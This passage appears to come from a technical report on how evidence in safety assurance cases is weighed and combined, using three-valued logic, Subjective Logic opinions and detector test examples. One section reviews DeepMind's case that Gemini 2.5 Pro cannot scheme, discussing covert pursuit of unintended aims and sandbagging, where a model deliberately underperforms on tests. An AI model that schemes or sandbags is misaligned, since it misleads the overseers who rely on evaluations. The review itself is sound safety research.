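Their example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the figures came only from planes that had survived. They showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home, and the low figure for engines suggested that planes hit there often did not return. The measured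 claim that surviving planes had more holes in the fuselage was true, but the useful claim that armour belonged there was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby let an assessor mark evidence as accepted once its weight passes a threshold, but advise against making any particular measure a rigid criterion. They recommend that assessors reason qualitatively and try different numbers to see what matters. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold and gives no process for obtaining the probabilities from experts. They suppose that both depend too much on the particular case, and leave practitioners to propose their own. The method therefore helps an assessor compare evidence, but practitioners must still decide how much weight makes evidence supportive rather than insufficient.

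### A review of a safety case from Google DeepMind

Outside reviewers have tried weighing evidence in this way on a published safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to do this, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. It tested for both and concluded that the model fell short.

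Six people carried out the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), working about a day a week for three months. They came from the AI Governance Taskforce of the non-profit Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, is one of the two originators of Assurance 2.0. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the work began and was able to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

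Two members of the team weighed the test results. For each claim, they considered whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They also considered whether the tests measured the ability in question, whether the model had clearly performed poorly, and whether poor performance on the tests implied inability in real use. They then rated the evidence as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. They reported no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the test results overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured.

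The results moderately confirmed that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the company's tests, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The verdicts on situational awareness were similar, with moderate confirmation of a claim about the behaviours the tests measured and weak confirmation that the model lacked the ability in deployment.

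The difference comes from P(E | ¬C). Widespread failure on such tests would be surprising if the model had shown robust stealth on them, so failure is good evidence for the narrow claim. It would be much less surprising from a model that had stealth in deployment. Such a model might fail the tests because it was bad at planning or using tools, or because it lacked memory, information or access that other software might supply in deployment. As an invented example, suppose the failures had a 90% chance of occurring if either claim was true, a 15% chance if the narrow claim was false and a 50% chance if the broad claim was false. The likelihood ratio would be 6 for the narrow claim and 1.8 for the broad one.

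A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This hardly affects a claim about what the model showed in the tests, but it is a serious problem for a claim about what the model can do, because a model capable of scheming might hide that ability. The reviewers found no argument in the safety case that ruled out sandbagging.

The number of tests also overstated the evidence, because repeated failures on similar tests are much weaker evidence than failures on different kinds of test. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on a single pattern, and the reviewers estimated that the set amounted to about three distinct tests.

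The two people who weighed the evidence found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, and they recommend it if time permits. However, they reported that "the outputs were not directly useful". This may be partly because the categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a claim is true. A decision-maker cannot tell from "moderate confirmation" whether to accept the narrow claim, and the reviewers set no threshold for accepting it.

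The reviewers found more concrete objections by looking for counterexamples. The safety case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The reviewers cited a faulty 2024 software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and a bad software release in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Whether these examples are sound depends on what "severe" means. The reviewers set the level at $1 billion, and the Knight Capital loss is below that. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that standard.

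Under the DNV criteria, the evidence for the broad claims would be insufficient because its interpretation is disputed and the developer produced it. The developer made its tests public, so others could repeat them and remove the doubt about the source, but the doubt about interpretation would remain. An assessor also could not easily assume that the model is unable to scheme, because scheming is covert by definition and a breach of that assumption would be hard to detect.

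### Would two assessors give the same label?

Hafver and colleagues had not tested their method on a real case when they published it. Their criteria replace one large judgement with several smaller ones, such as whether a data set is "large enough", a source "trusted" or a means of control "reliable". Two careful people could judge these differently. Confirmation measures have the same weakness, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe assessments of confidence as subjective judgements.

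Neither group reports a study of how often independent assessors agree when they use its method. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks, where the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It corrects the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) measured how closely two safety experts agreed when rating 171 machine-written doubts about two industrial safety arguments. One argument was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored three parts of each doubt from 0 to 2: what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

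The lowest kappa, −0.02, is for the reasons given in the cruise-control doubts. The two experts gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%), but both gave the top score to most of the doubts, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most scores fall into one category, so −0.02 makes the agreement look worse than it was, though the experts still differed on nearly half the items.

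Verdicts on whole systems can vary as much. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 "skills", which are add-on capabilities for AI agents that do medical research. They reached the same verdict on 28, and kappa was 0.27 even with partial credit for near misses. The experts had no shared reference examples to calibrate their scores beforehand. The people who labelled Wikipedia claims had higher agreement than any of these experts, but they judged short sentences and could often point to the sentence that supported or refuted the claim.

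Stricter instructions might narrow such differences. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, specify which engineering record an assessor must inspect for each security control and how to score it from 0 to 3. They do not accept narrative statements as evidence, and they argue that the records fully determine the scores when the scoring guide and system version are fixed. An assessor still needs some judgement to match each record to a score.

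Assessors who use the DNV criteria could likewise agree in advance which records would satisfy each criterion. For example, they could require a signed report from a laboratory with no financial tie to the developer to satisfy the source criterion. Even small disagreements would still matter, because whether an assessor accepts a claim can depend on whether the evidence is rated "insufficient" or "supportive".

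The DeepMind reviewers recommend that people assess the evidence separately before discussing it, so that the first opinion does not influence the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that the assessors reach the final judgement by consensus. If the assessors still disagree about what the evidence means, its interpretation is controversial under the DNV criteria, and the evidence is therefore insufficient. This rule is cautious, but it lets one stubborn assessor block a claim, and Hafver and colleagues do not say whose disagreement counts.

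## How do the labels pass from evidence to the top claim?

After labelling the leaf claims, an assessor has to work out what the labels imply for the top claim. Hafver and colleagues do this with three-valued logic, in which a claim is true, false or insufficient. "True" means only that the evidence is strong enough to accept the claim, so later evidence may overturn it. The value of each claim above the leaves follows from the values of the claims directly below it, one step at a time up to the top claim.

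### "And", "or" and "not" with three values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* describes one of the simplest ways to add a third value to ordinary logic. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced it in 1938 for computations that may never give a result.

| A and B | B true | B insufficient | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | True | Insufficient | False |
| A insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | False |
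| A false | False | False | False |

| A or B | B true | B insufficient | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | True | True | True |
| A insufficient | True | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| A false | True | Insufficient | False |

| A | Not A |
|---|---|
| True | False |
| Insufficient | Insufficient |
| False | True |

Any entry can be worked out by replacing each insufficient claim with "true" and then with "false". If the result is the same every time, the entry is that result. If the result varies, the entry is "insufficient". Suppose the cone detector must find at least 97% of cones and must also report phantom cones in fewer than 1% of frames. The test refuted the first requirement, and nobody has tested the second. The combined requirement is false because it would fail whatever a phantom-cone test showed.

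The tables can also be written with numbers. If true is 1, insufficient is ½ and false is 0, then "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The ½ only marks a place between false and true and is not a probability of 50%.

The tables lose some information because they use only the labels and ignore what the claims are about. For example, the evidence from the 2,440 test cones is insufficient for both "recall is at least 95%" and "recall is below 95%". The table for "or" therefore gives "insufficient" for the claim that one or the other holds, although one of them must. If the labels at the bottom are right, the tables sometimes give "insufficient" when a definite answer is possible, but they never give a wrong definite answer.

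### Steps that rest on a side claim

The claim that the cone detector finds at least 94% of highway cones rests on a supporting claim about the test cones and a side claim that those cones represent the ones on highways. For such steps, Hafver and colleagues propose that the conclusion takes the value of the supporting claim if the side claim is true, and is otherwise labelled insufficient. If an assessor instead joined the two claims with "and", a false side claim would make the conclusion false.

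| Value of the conclusion | Side claim true | Side claim insufficient | Side claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument true | True | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Supporting argument insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Supporting argument false | False | Insufficient | Insufficient |

If all the test cones turn out to have stood in daylight, the side claim is false, but the detector may still find 94% of highway cones. Calling the conclusion false would mean asserting that the detector misses more than 6% of them, which nobody has observed. A failure in a test with corrupted images also leaves the conclusion insufficient, for the same reason.

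Bloomfield and Rushby had already recognised that side claims have a special role, but they treat them logically like any other subclaim. They argue that two formulas are equivalent:

side claim → (subclaims → parent claim)

(side claim and subclaims) → parent claim

Here the arrow means "if … then". Under both formulas, the parent claim is true when the side claim and the subclaims are all true. The formulas don't determine its value when any of those is false, so a method for passing labels upward needs another rule for that case. In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the distinction between side claims and subclaims methodological rather than logical, but they recommend keeping side claims separate because these are often the main source of remaining doubt.

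### A crack detector compared with human inspectors

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate their rule on a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images. The question is whether it does as well as experts who inspect the same kind of surface in person, close up. In outline, their case looks like this:

- Top claim: the tool detects cracks as well as experts do in a close-up inspection. **Insufficient**
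  - Supporting claim: on a set of test images, the tool's hit rate is as good as the experts' hit rate on the same images. **True**
  - Side claim: the experts' performance on images represents their performance in person. **Insufficient**
    - The test images have a similar distribution to the images collected in inspections. **True**
    - The images cover at least the areas that a close-up inspection would cover. **Assumed true**
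    - Defeater: experts might generally find more cracks in person than in images. **Insufficient**

Hafver and colleagues take the supporting claim to be true because the test result was clear and statistically valid, and they trust the people and methods behind it. They suppose, for the example, that knowledge of the image distribution is also strong. They accept the coverage as an assumption because the team can control and check it.

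The side claim needs the defeater to be false. The defeater is labelled insufficient, so its negation is insufficient too. Joining that negation to the two true claims with "and" makes the side claim insufficient, which makes the top claim insufficient, however good the image test was. Ten times as many test images would not help, because they would still compare the tool with experts who were looking at images.

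If the doubt is correct, experts might, for example, find 80 out of 100 cracks in images but 90 in person. A tool that finds 80 would match the experts' result on images but fall short of their result in person, while a tool that finds 92 would exceed both. For both tools, the supporting claim is true and the side claim is false, but the top claim is false for the first tool and true for the second. Knowing whether the two lower claims are true is therefore not enough to determine whether the top claim is true.

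Anyone who has the figure of 90, though, can compare either tool directly with the in-person inspection and get a definite answer, without needing the experts' performance on images. The rule applies only to the written argument, so when a side claim fails, the team should check whether the new facts support a different one.

### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, also use three values. Their rules for the bottom of an argument are:

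| What is at the bottom | Value |
|---|---|
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Insufficient |
| An assumption that the authors have marked and justified | True |
| A doubt that the authors have accepted as a residual risk | False |
| A claim argued in a separate case | The value from that case, or insufficient if there is none |
| Evidence for a claim about something measured | The claim is true if the evidence is present, and otherwise insufficient |

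The measured claim usually supports a more useful one, such as a claim about reliability. If the measured claim and any side claim are labelled true, the useful claim is labelled true when the evidence strongly confirms it, false when the evidence strongly counts against it, and insufficient when the evidence is weak.

An accepted doubt is scored as false, which stops it from blocking the claims above it, even though the doubt may be legitimate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults. Somebody may legitimately doubt that it is safe because more than two faults could occur. The case's developers may accept this doubt only because they judge the risk small, without anyone having shown that a third fault cannot happen. A top claim can therefore be "true" while resting on assumptions and accepted risks, and a reader has to look further down the case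 to find them.

The software for Assurance 2.0 also treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box for each sound step, because a defeater records the reason for an objection. However, an unreviewed case can look the same as one that has survived a thorough review. The DNV criteria avoid this problem at the leaves, where a claim is insufficient until it has strong evidence or a controlled assumption.

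Further up the argument, a parent claim is labelled true if its side claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is labelled insufficient, even if one of the subclaims is false. Bloomfield and colleagues generally don't pass "false" upward because that would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, if a car's camera finds every cone, the car can avoid them all. But a car whose camera misses some cones won't necessarily hit one, because its radar may detect them. The camera's failure removes this argument for the car's safety without showing that the car is unsafe.

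For a step with one supporting claim and one side claim, Assurance 2.0 and the DNV rule agree on eight of the nine combinations. They differ when the supporting claim is false and the side claim is true. The DNV rule then makes the conclusion false, while Assurance 2.0 makes it insufficient. Which answer is right depends on what the side claim establishes:

- If the test cones are representative of highway cones, poor recall in the test is good evidence of poor recall on highways, and "false" can pass upward.
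- If the side claim is only that the test cones are harder to see than highway cones, a pass in the test supports the claim about highways, but a failure does not refute it. The detector might do well on the easier cones.

The DNV rule therefore works only if the side claim ensures that the supporting claim and the conclusion are either both true or both false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that "false" can pass upward in that situation, but their software does not interpret the wording of claims and so cannot detect it. Authors have to mark it by adding an "exact defeater", which is the precise negation of the claim it attacks. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in May 2024, their software did not yet support reasoning with false claims.

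Passing "true" upward also requires that the subclaims and side claim together guarantee the parent claim. For example, an argument over a complete list of hazards must also consider them in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that if the subclaims only strongly suggest the parent, the step is either fallacious or missing subclaims. In their earlier report, they concede that some steps cannot meet this standard and ask for arguments to be "as deductive as possible". The step from test images to real roads is probably one such step. An assessor who passes "true" up such a step has judged that the remaining gap does not matter, but the label at the top does not show this judgement.

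### Does one unsettled leaf swamp the whole case?

Suppose a safety case has 200 leaf claims, all of them necessary, and 199 are true. If the last one is insufficient, the top claim is insufficient, just as it would be if nobody had collected any evidence. This result seems to disregard all the work done to establish the other 199 claims.

Hafver and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that some uncertainties may matter more than others. They reply that nobody should accept an argument while uncertainties remain, so an assessor who finds an insufficient label should refine the argument. Their diagrams give insufficient claims orange borders, so a reader of the crack-detection case can trace these borders from the top claim down to the doubt about in-person inspections and see that the next job is to compare the experts' results in person with their results on images.

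This reply works well when only a few leaves are insufficient. If there are twenty, the labels show where they are but not which to address first. The assessor could change one label at a time to "true" and see whether the top claim changes, but when two necessary claims are insufficient, changing either one alone has no effect.

More testing cannot settle every leaf either. If the true recall is almost exactly 95%, the team may have to build the argument on 94% instead, provided the rest of the system can tolerate the lower recall.

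Following the labels can also lead the team to the wrong part of the case. Suppose a developer restates "the car is safe around cones" as "the detector finds 95% of cones", and a reviewer objects that this misses cones detected too late. The safety claim becomes insufficient, but everything under the 95% claim keeps its label, even though the team may have collected that evidence for the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that doubt arguably should spread downward as well as upward. They conclude that any rule for spreading it is open to dispute, because a calculation cannot determine which parts of a case need correction.

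### Does an insufficient leaf always make the top claim insufficient?

Hafver and colleagues state that any uncertain claim or defeater will make the top claim uncertain. This is correct for their crack-detection case, in which every other leaf is true and the argument needs all of them, but not in general under Kleene's tables.

One exception is when another required claim is false. The cone detector that has failed its 97% recall requirement also fails the combined requirement, even though the evidence about phantom cones is insufficient. A team that thought the combined requirement was still unsettled might pay for a phantom-cone test when it already had reason to replace or improve the detector.

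The other exception is an argument in which either of two subclaims is enough to support the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a general argument about electric lights, in which a bulb will last long enough if it is an LED or if its label promises 10,000 hours. Evidence that the bulb is an LED is then enough, even if nobody has checked the label.

Real alternatives are less common than they seem, however. Suppose a system has two redundant parts, A and B, either of which can keep it safe. The claim "A works or B works" would let the author argue only about A, although nobody knows in advance which part will fail. The two parts might also interfere with each other when both are working. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore divide the argument into three subclaims, one for A working alone, one for B working alone and one for both working together, and require all three.

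The statement by Hafver and colleagues fits the ordinary steps of Assurance 2.0 better than it fits Kleene's tables. In the ordinary steps, a parent claim with one false subclaim and one insufficient subclaim is insufficient.

### Why not use a probability instead?

Probabilities would help to rank the unsettled claims, and Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their side-claim rule into a formula:

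P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

Here A is the supporting argument, B is the side claim and C is the conclusion. If B holds, C is as probable as A. Otherwise, C gets a probability of 0.5, which stands for complete ignorance.

Suppose the crack detector's image test gives P(A) = 0.99, and P(B) is 0.5 because nobody knows whether experts do better in person. Then P(C) is 0.495 + 0.25, or about 0.75. Raising P(A) to 1 would hardly change this, while raising P(B) to 0.9 would bring P(C) to 0.94, so effort is better spent on the side claim. This kind of sensitivity analysis is not possible with the labels.

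Hafver and colleagues nevertheless warn against using it, because probabilities may suggest more precision than the available knowledge supports. The figure of 0.75 depends heavily on two values of 0.5 that nobody measured, yet a reader may take it to mean that the crack detector probably matches the experts. A well-tested side claim and a supporting claim with a known probability of 0.75 would give the same result, although the assessor would know much more. Bloomfield and Rushby do calculate probabilities, but only after assessors have checked the logic of the argument and looked for defeaters.

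Using 0.5 for ignorance causes a further problem when an argument has many claims. Suppose a top claim requires ten independent claims to be true, and nobody knows anything about them. If each has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all ten are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the top claim looks almost certainly false. If the top claim needs only one of the ten to be true, its probability is about 0.999, so it looks almost certainly true. Kleene's tables give "insufficient" in both cases.

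## Can belief and ignorance be given numbers?

If ten unknown claims each get a probability of 0.5, the claim that all ten hold looks almost certainly false. A single number has to express both how likely a claim is and how little anyone knows about it. Subjective Logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, uses separate numbers for the two. It describes an assessor's view of a claim as a subjective opinion, a triple that sums to one:

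- Belief (b) is the weight of evidence for the claim.
- Disbelief (d) is the weight of evidence against it.
- Uncertainty (u) is the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted.

The three extreme opinions correspond to the three labels. The strongest supportive evidence gives (1, 0, 0), the strongest refuting evidence gives (0, 1, 0), and a complete lack of evidence gives (0, 0, 1). Most opinions fall between these.

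### From counts to an opinion

Suppose an assessor has r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones. The formulas also need a prior weight, W, which sets how quickly uncertainty falls as observations accumulate. For a yes-or-no question it is usually 2. If N is the total of r, s and W, the opinion is

b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

The table shows three detectors that have found exactly half of the objects in their tests, or have had no test at all.

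| Found | Missed | Opinion (b, d, u) | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.5 |
| 499 | 499 | (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) | 0.5 |

A plain probability of 0.5 could describe any of the detectors. But the opinions show that nothing is known about the first detector, while the third is known to be poor.

The last column also depends on a fourth number, the base rate a. This is the probability the assessor would give before seeing any evidence, and it is often 0.5. The expected probability is b + a × u, so the base rate is the fraction of the uncertainty that counts in the claim's favour.

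For the ten unknown claims, Subjective Logic's rule for "and" gives (0, 0, 1), which correctly shows that nobody knows whether they all hold. But the rule also multiplies the base rates, so the expected probability is again about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰). The method therefore solves the problem only for readers who look at the whole opinion rather than just the expected probability.

Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over all the possible success rates that is higher where a rate is more plausible. Its two parameters are

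α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W.

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the curve is flat before there is any evidence and narrows as observations accumulate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use "first-order confidence" for the share of an opinion committed to belief or disbelief, and "second-order confidence" for the narrowness of the curve.

The cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Adding the prior weight of 2 makes the denominator 2,442, so the opinion is (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008). The expected probability is 95.6%, and the middle 95% of the Beta distribution runs from 94.8% to 96.4%, which agrees with the Wilson interval for the same test.

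### What the cone detector's opinion is about

The 0.9558 is the belief that the detector will find a cone, not that it meets its requirement, because the opinion is based on counts of hits and misses. The disbelief of 0.0434 reflects the share of cones the detector missed, and misses are mostly a matter of chance from one cone to the next. Only the remaining 0.0008 represents a lack of knowledge.

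The same opinion therefore applies whether the requirement is 94%, 95% or 97%, although the test supported the first, was insufficient for the second and refuted the third. To tell these cases apart, the assessor has to go back to the Beta distribution and check how much of it lies above each requirement. More than 99.9% lies above 94%, about 93% lies above 95%, and less than 0.1% lies above 97%. An assessor who requires 95% probability before accepting or rejecting a claim would assign the same three labels as before.

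Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements, how to choose target values, and how much confidence the results justify. Their method combines opinions about the component's properties with opinions about the evidence for those properties to assess how much confidence a statement about the requirement deserves.

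### Why an uncertainty of 0.0008 misleads

The formula for uncertainty uses only the number of observations. Another 10,000 observations of cones in daylight would reduce the cone detector's uncertainty from 0.0008 to 0.00016, even if nobody had ever tested the detector at night.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* how much a pooled figure can hide. They tested a newer detector from the same YOLO family on 10,000 images from a large set of driving scenes and measured how often it found people.

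| Conditions | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25% |

The pooled opinion has almost no uncertainty, yet the detector found fewer than a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, and only 22 observations cover those conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp combined the separate opinions according to how often each condition occurs. This gave the same expected recall as the pooled opinion and about 21 times the uncertainty, but that uncertainty is still only 0.0017. An engineer could not tell from a single summary figure, even a better one, that the problem is fog.

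Separate opinions also show where the base rate matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the expected recall by less than 0.05 percentage points in clear daylight, but increases it from 22% to 28% in fog at dawn or dusk. In the most extreme case, the test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Recall there was 0%, but the opinion is (0, 0.33, 0.67), which is two-thirds uncertainty because it is based on a single truck.

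Splitting the data doesn't help if the labels are wrong or if an important condition is not on the list. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add uncertainty to account for doubts about the data, and the amount added matters a great deal. An assessor who raises the uncertainty from 0.0008 to 0.1 is treating 2,440 cones as if they were 18, since 18 observations would give an uncertainty of 2 / (18 + 2) = 0.1.

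### Why a single metric overstates performance

A measured recall is a fraction of a finite test set, while safety depends on the failure rate in use. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that the difference between these depends on the model, on the data and on how well anyone has specified the environment and the task. They propose a rule for including doubts about all three, called trust discounting. If t is the belief that a measurement is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is

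b′ = t × b

d′ = t × d

u′ = 1 − b′ − d′

Distrust reduces belief and disbelief by the same proportion and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. With t = 0.9, the cone detector's opinion becomes about (0.86, 0.04, 0.10), and with t = 0 it becomes (0, 0, 1). This agrees with the rule that a false side claim makes a conclusion insufficient, not refuted.

Herd and Burton apply the rule to a network that classifies German traffic signs. It must recognise construction signs so that an automated highway driving function can hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 of these signs, a recall of 98%, which gives the opinion (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). They first replace the 98% with 95.6%, the lower end of the interval from the Beta distribution. They then discount for calibration, or how well the network's output probabilities match its actual success rate. The calibration is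 good, with a belief of 0.995, but the discount raises the uncertainty to 0.01 and lowers the bound to 94%.

The last step concerns how many combinations of conditions, such as time of day, fog and road surface, the test data cover. Herd and Burton didn't measure this but tried a range of values. The lower bound falls to 91% if the data cover 99% of the combinations, and to 70% if they cover 90%. They conclude that a cautious engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%.

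The general point is sound, but the exact figures are less secure because Herd and Burton describe their intervals as 95% intervals, while the published bounds fit 99% intervals. For 470 hits and 10 misses, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 96.2%, or about 95% after the calibration discount. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a plain-language account of the same example from Herd's institute, Fraunhofer IKS, gives these bounds as 96% and about 95%.

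It is also questionable whether bad calibration should lower trust in the recall at all. Herd and Burton reason that it can cause misclassifications and so distort the counts, but any sign the network missed for that reason is already among the 10 misses. Incomplete test coverage is a better reason to discount the recall, because misses in untested conditions aren't counted.

The rule is also very sensitive to small doubts. An uncertainty of 0.01 corresponds to about 200 observations, so a doubt of half a percentage point about calibration had the same effect as removing more than half of the 480 signs. With that doubt, the uncertainty could never fall below 0.005, the equivalent of about 400 observations, however many signs the testers added. A limit is reasonable, because more data of the same kind can't remove a doubt about the data, but nobody has shown that this particular limit is right.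 Herd and Burton acknowledge that the resulting distributions express subjective trust, and that further studies are needed to show how well they capture the real statistical uncertainty.

### Steps that depend on an assumption

To carry opinions up an argument, the main tool is conditional deduction. It follows an ordinary rule of probability, in which P is a premise and C a conclusion:

Pr(C) = Pr(P) × Pr(C if P is true) + Pr(¬P) × Pr(C if P is false)

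The formula that Hafver and colleagues derived from their side-claim rule is a special case in which the last probability is always 0.5. Subjective Logic replaces each probability with an opinion, so an assessor who doesn't know what happens when the premise is false can enter (0, 0, 1).

In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) use three numbers to assess claims about a traffic-sign classifier: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The premise is that the camera works correctly and conditions stay within the specification. They had no measurements of this, so they converted an expert-style judgement, "very likely true with high confidence", to (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). If the premise holds, the classifier's test results apply: it found 500 signs and missed 10. If the premise fails, something must detect the failure and switch the function off. They assumed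 they had no information on whether this would happen, so they assigned it (0, 0, 1).

The opinion about the top claim came out as (0.89, 0.018, 0.092), with an expected probability of 98%. This is as high as the measured recall, even though half of the argument had no evidence, because the deduction operator calculates the conclusion's base rate from the opinions that carry information. Here only the test results did, so the uncertain part of the opinion was given a base rate of about 98%. With a base rate of 0.5, the same triple would give an expected probability of 94%.

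The lower end of the 95% interval, 89.6%, shows that some evidence is missing. An engineer who reported only the expected probability would hide the fact that nobody knew what would happen if the camera failed.

### An operator for each kind of step

Herd and colleagues extend this approach to whole safety arguments in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and they give each link an operator that depends on the kind of reasoning involved.

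| Kind of step | Operator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One premise supports a conclusion | Conditional deduction | Combines the opinion about the premise with opinions about the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false |
| The conclusion needs every subclaim | Multiplication ("and") | Disbelief in any subclaim counts against the whole |
| Any one subclaim is enough | Co-multiplication ("or") | Belief in any subclaim counts for the whole |
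| Independent sources support the same claim | Cumulative fusion | Adds up the evidence, so uncertainty falls |
| Sources overlap | Averaging fusion | Averages them, so no evidence counts twice |
| Sources differ in confidence | Weighted fusion | Gives the more confident sources more influence |
| A goal depends on an assumption | Conditional deduction, or none | Works the assumption into the opinion, or leaves the goal marked as conditional |

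The two conditional opinions on each link are a numerical form of Toulmin's warrant, the reason why the premise bears on the conclusion.

Herd and colleagues try this on a small argument:

- Top goal, which holds under one assumption and needs both goals below.
  - First goal: a hazard is mitigated, with two independent lines of support.
    - One line rests on evidence 1.
    - The other has no evidence.
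  - Second goal, for which either of two mitigation measures is enough.
    - One measure rests on evidence 2.
    - The other rests on evidence 3.

For every supporting step, they set the opinion about the conclusion to (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. They then compare three sets of evidence.

| Scenario | Evidence 1 | Evidence 2 | Evidence 3 | Top goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
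| Full evidence | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| Partial evidence | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |
| No evidence | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

With full evidence, the remaining uncertainty of 0.14 comes from slight doubt about each step of the argument. More tests could not reduce it, so the team would have to justify the steps better. With partial evidence, disbelief of 0.1 and 0.3 in the two mitigation measures leads to disbelief of only 0.05 in the top goal, because the second goal fails only if both measures fail. With no evidence, the top goal is completely uncertain, as it should be.

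The first goal has a line of support with no evidence, which does no harm because fusion treats that line as an optional extra. The result would be very different if the goal needed both lines. With full evidence, the supported line has the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) and the other has (0, 0, 1). Multiplying them gives about (0.32, 0, 0.68). The uncertainty is now high, but it is odd that the combination has any belief when nobody knows whether one of its two necessary parts is true. The multiplication operator adds this belief to keep the expected probability consistent. Choosing the wrong operator for a step could therefore change the result far more than most new evidence would.

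Herd and colleagues describe the setting of (0, 1, 0) for a false premise as conservative, and it does prevent anyone from accepting a claim whose support has failed. But it also counts the false premise as evidence against the claim, even for a car whose radar might detect the cones that its camera misses. An assessor who doesn't know whether the radar would work could enter (0, 0, 1) instead, which would leave the claim unsettled if the premise failed. When there are few data on what happens if a premise is false, Herd and colleagues recommend a prior with high disbelief, which treats a lack of evidence as refuting evidence.

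A similar confusion appears in their test of the assumption. They vary the opinion about it to see how this affects the top goal, and they label one setting "full uncertainty" although its values, (0, 1, 0), represent total disbelief. Full uncertainty would be (0, 0, 1), which they correctly use for missing evidence elsewhere in the paper. If the top goal can't hold without the assumption, total disbelief in the assumption refutes the goal, while full uncertainty means that somebody needs to investigate. The formulas distinguish the two only if people enter the right numbers.

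### The case against numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve earlier techniques. They published a journal version in 2017. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, six used opinions or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Most had been proposed with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce these examples and then looked for similar ones that gave implausible answers.

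They reproduced examples for ten techniques and found counterexamples for nine, including a technique based on the same kind of opinions and Beta distributions as Subjective Logic. Only two of the twelve techniques had been assessed empirically at all.

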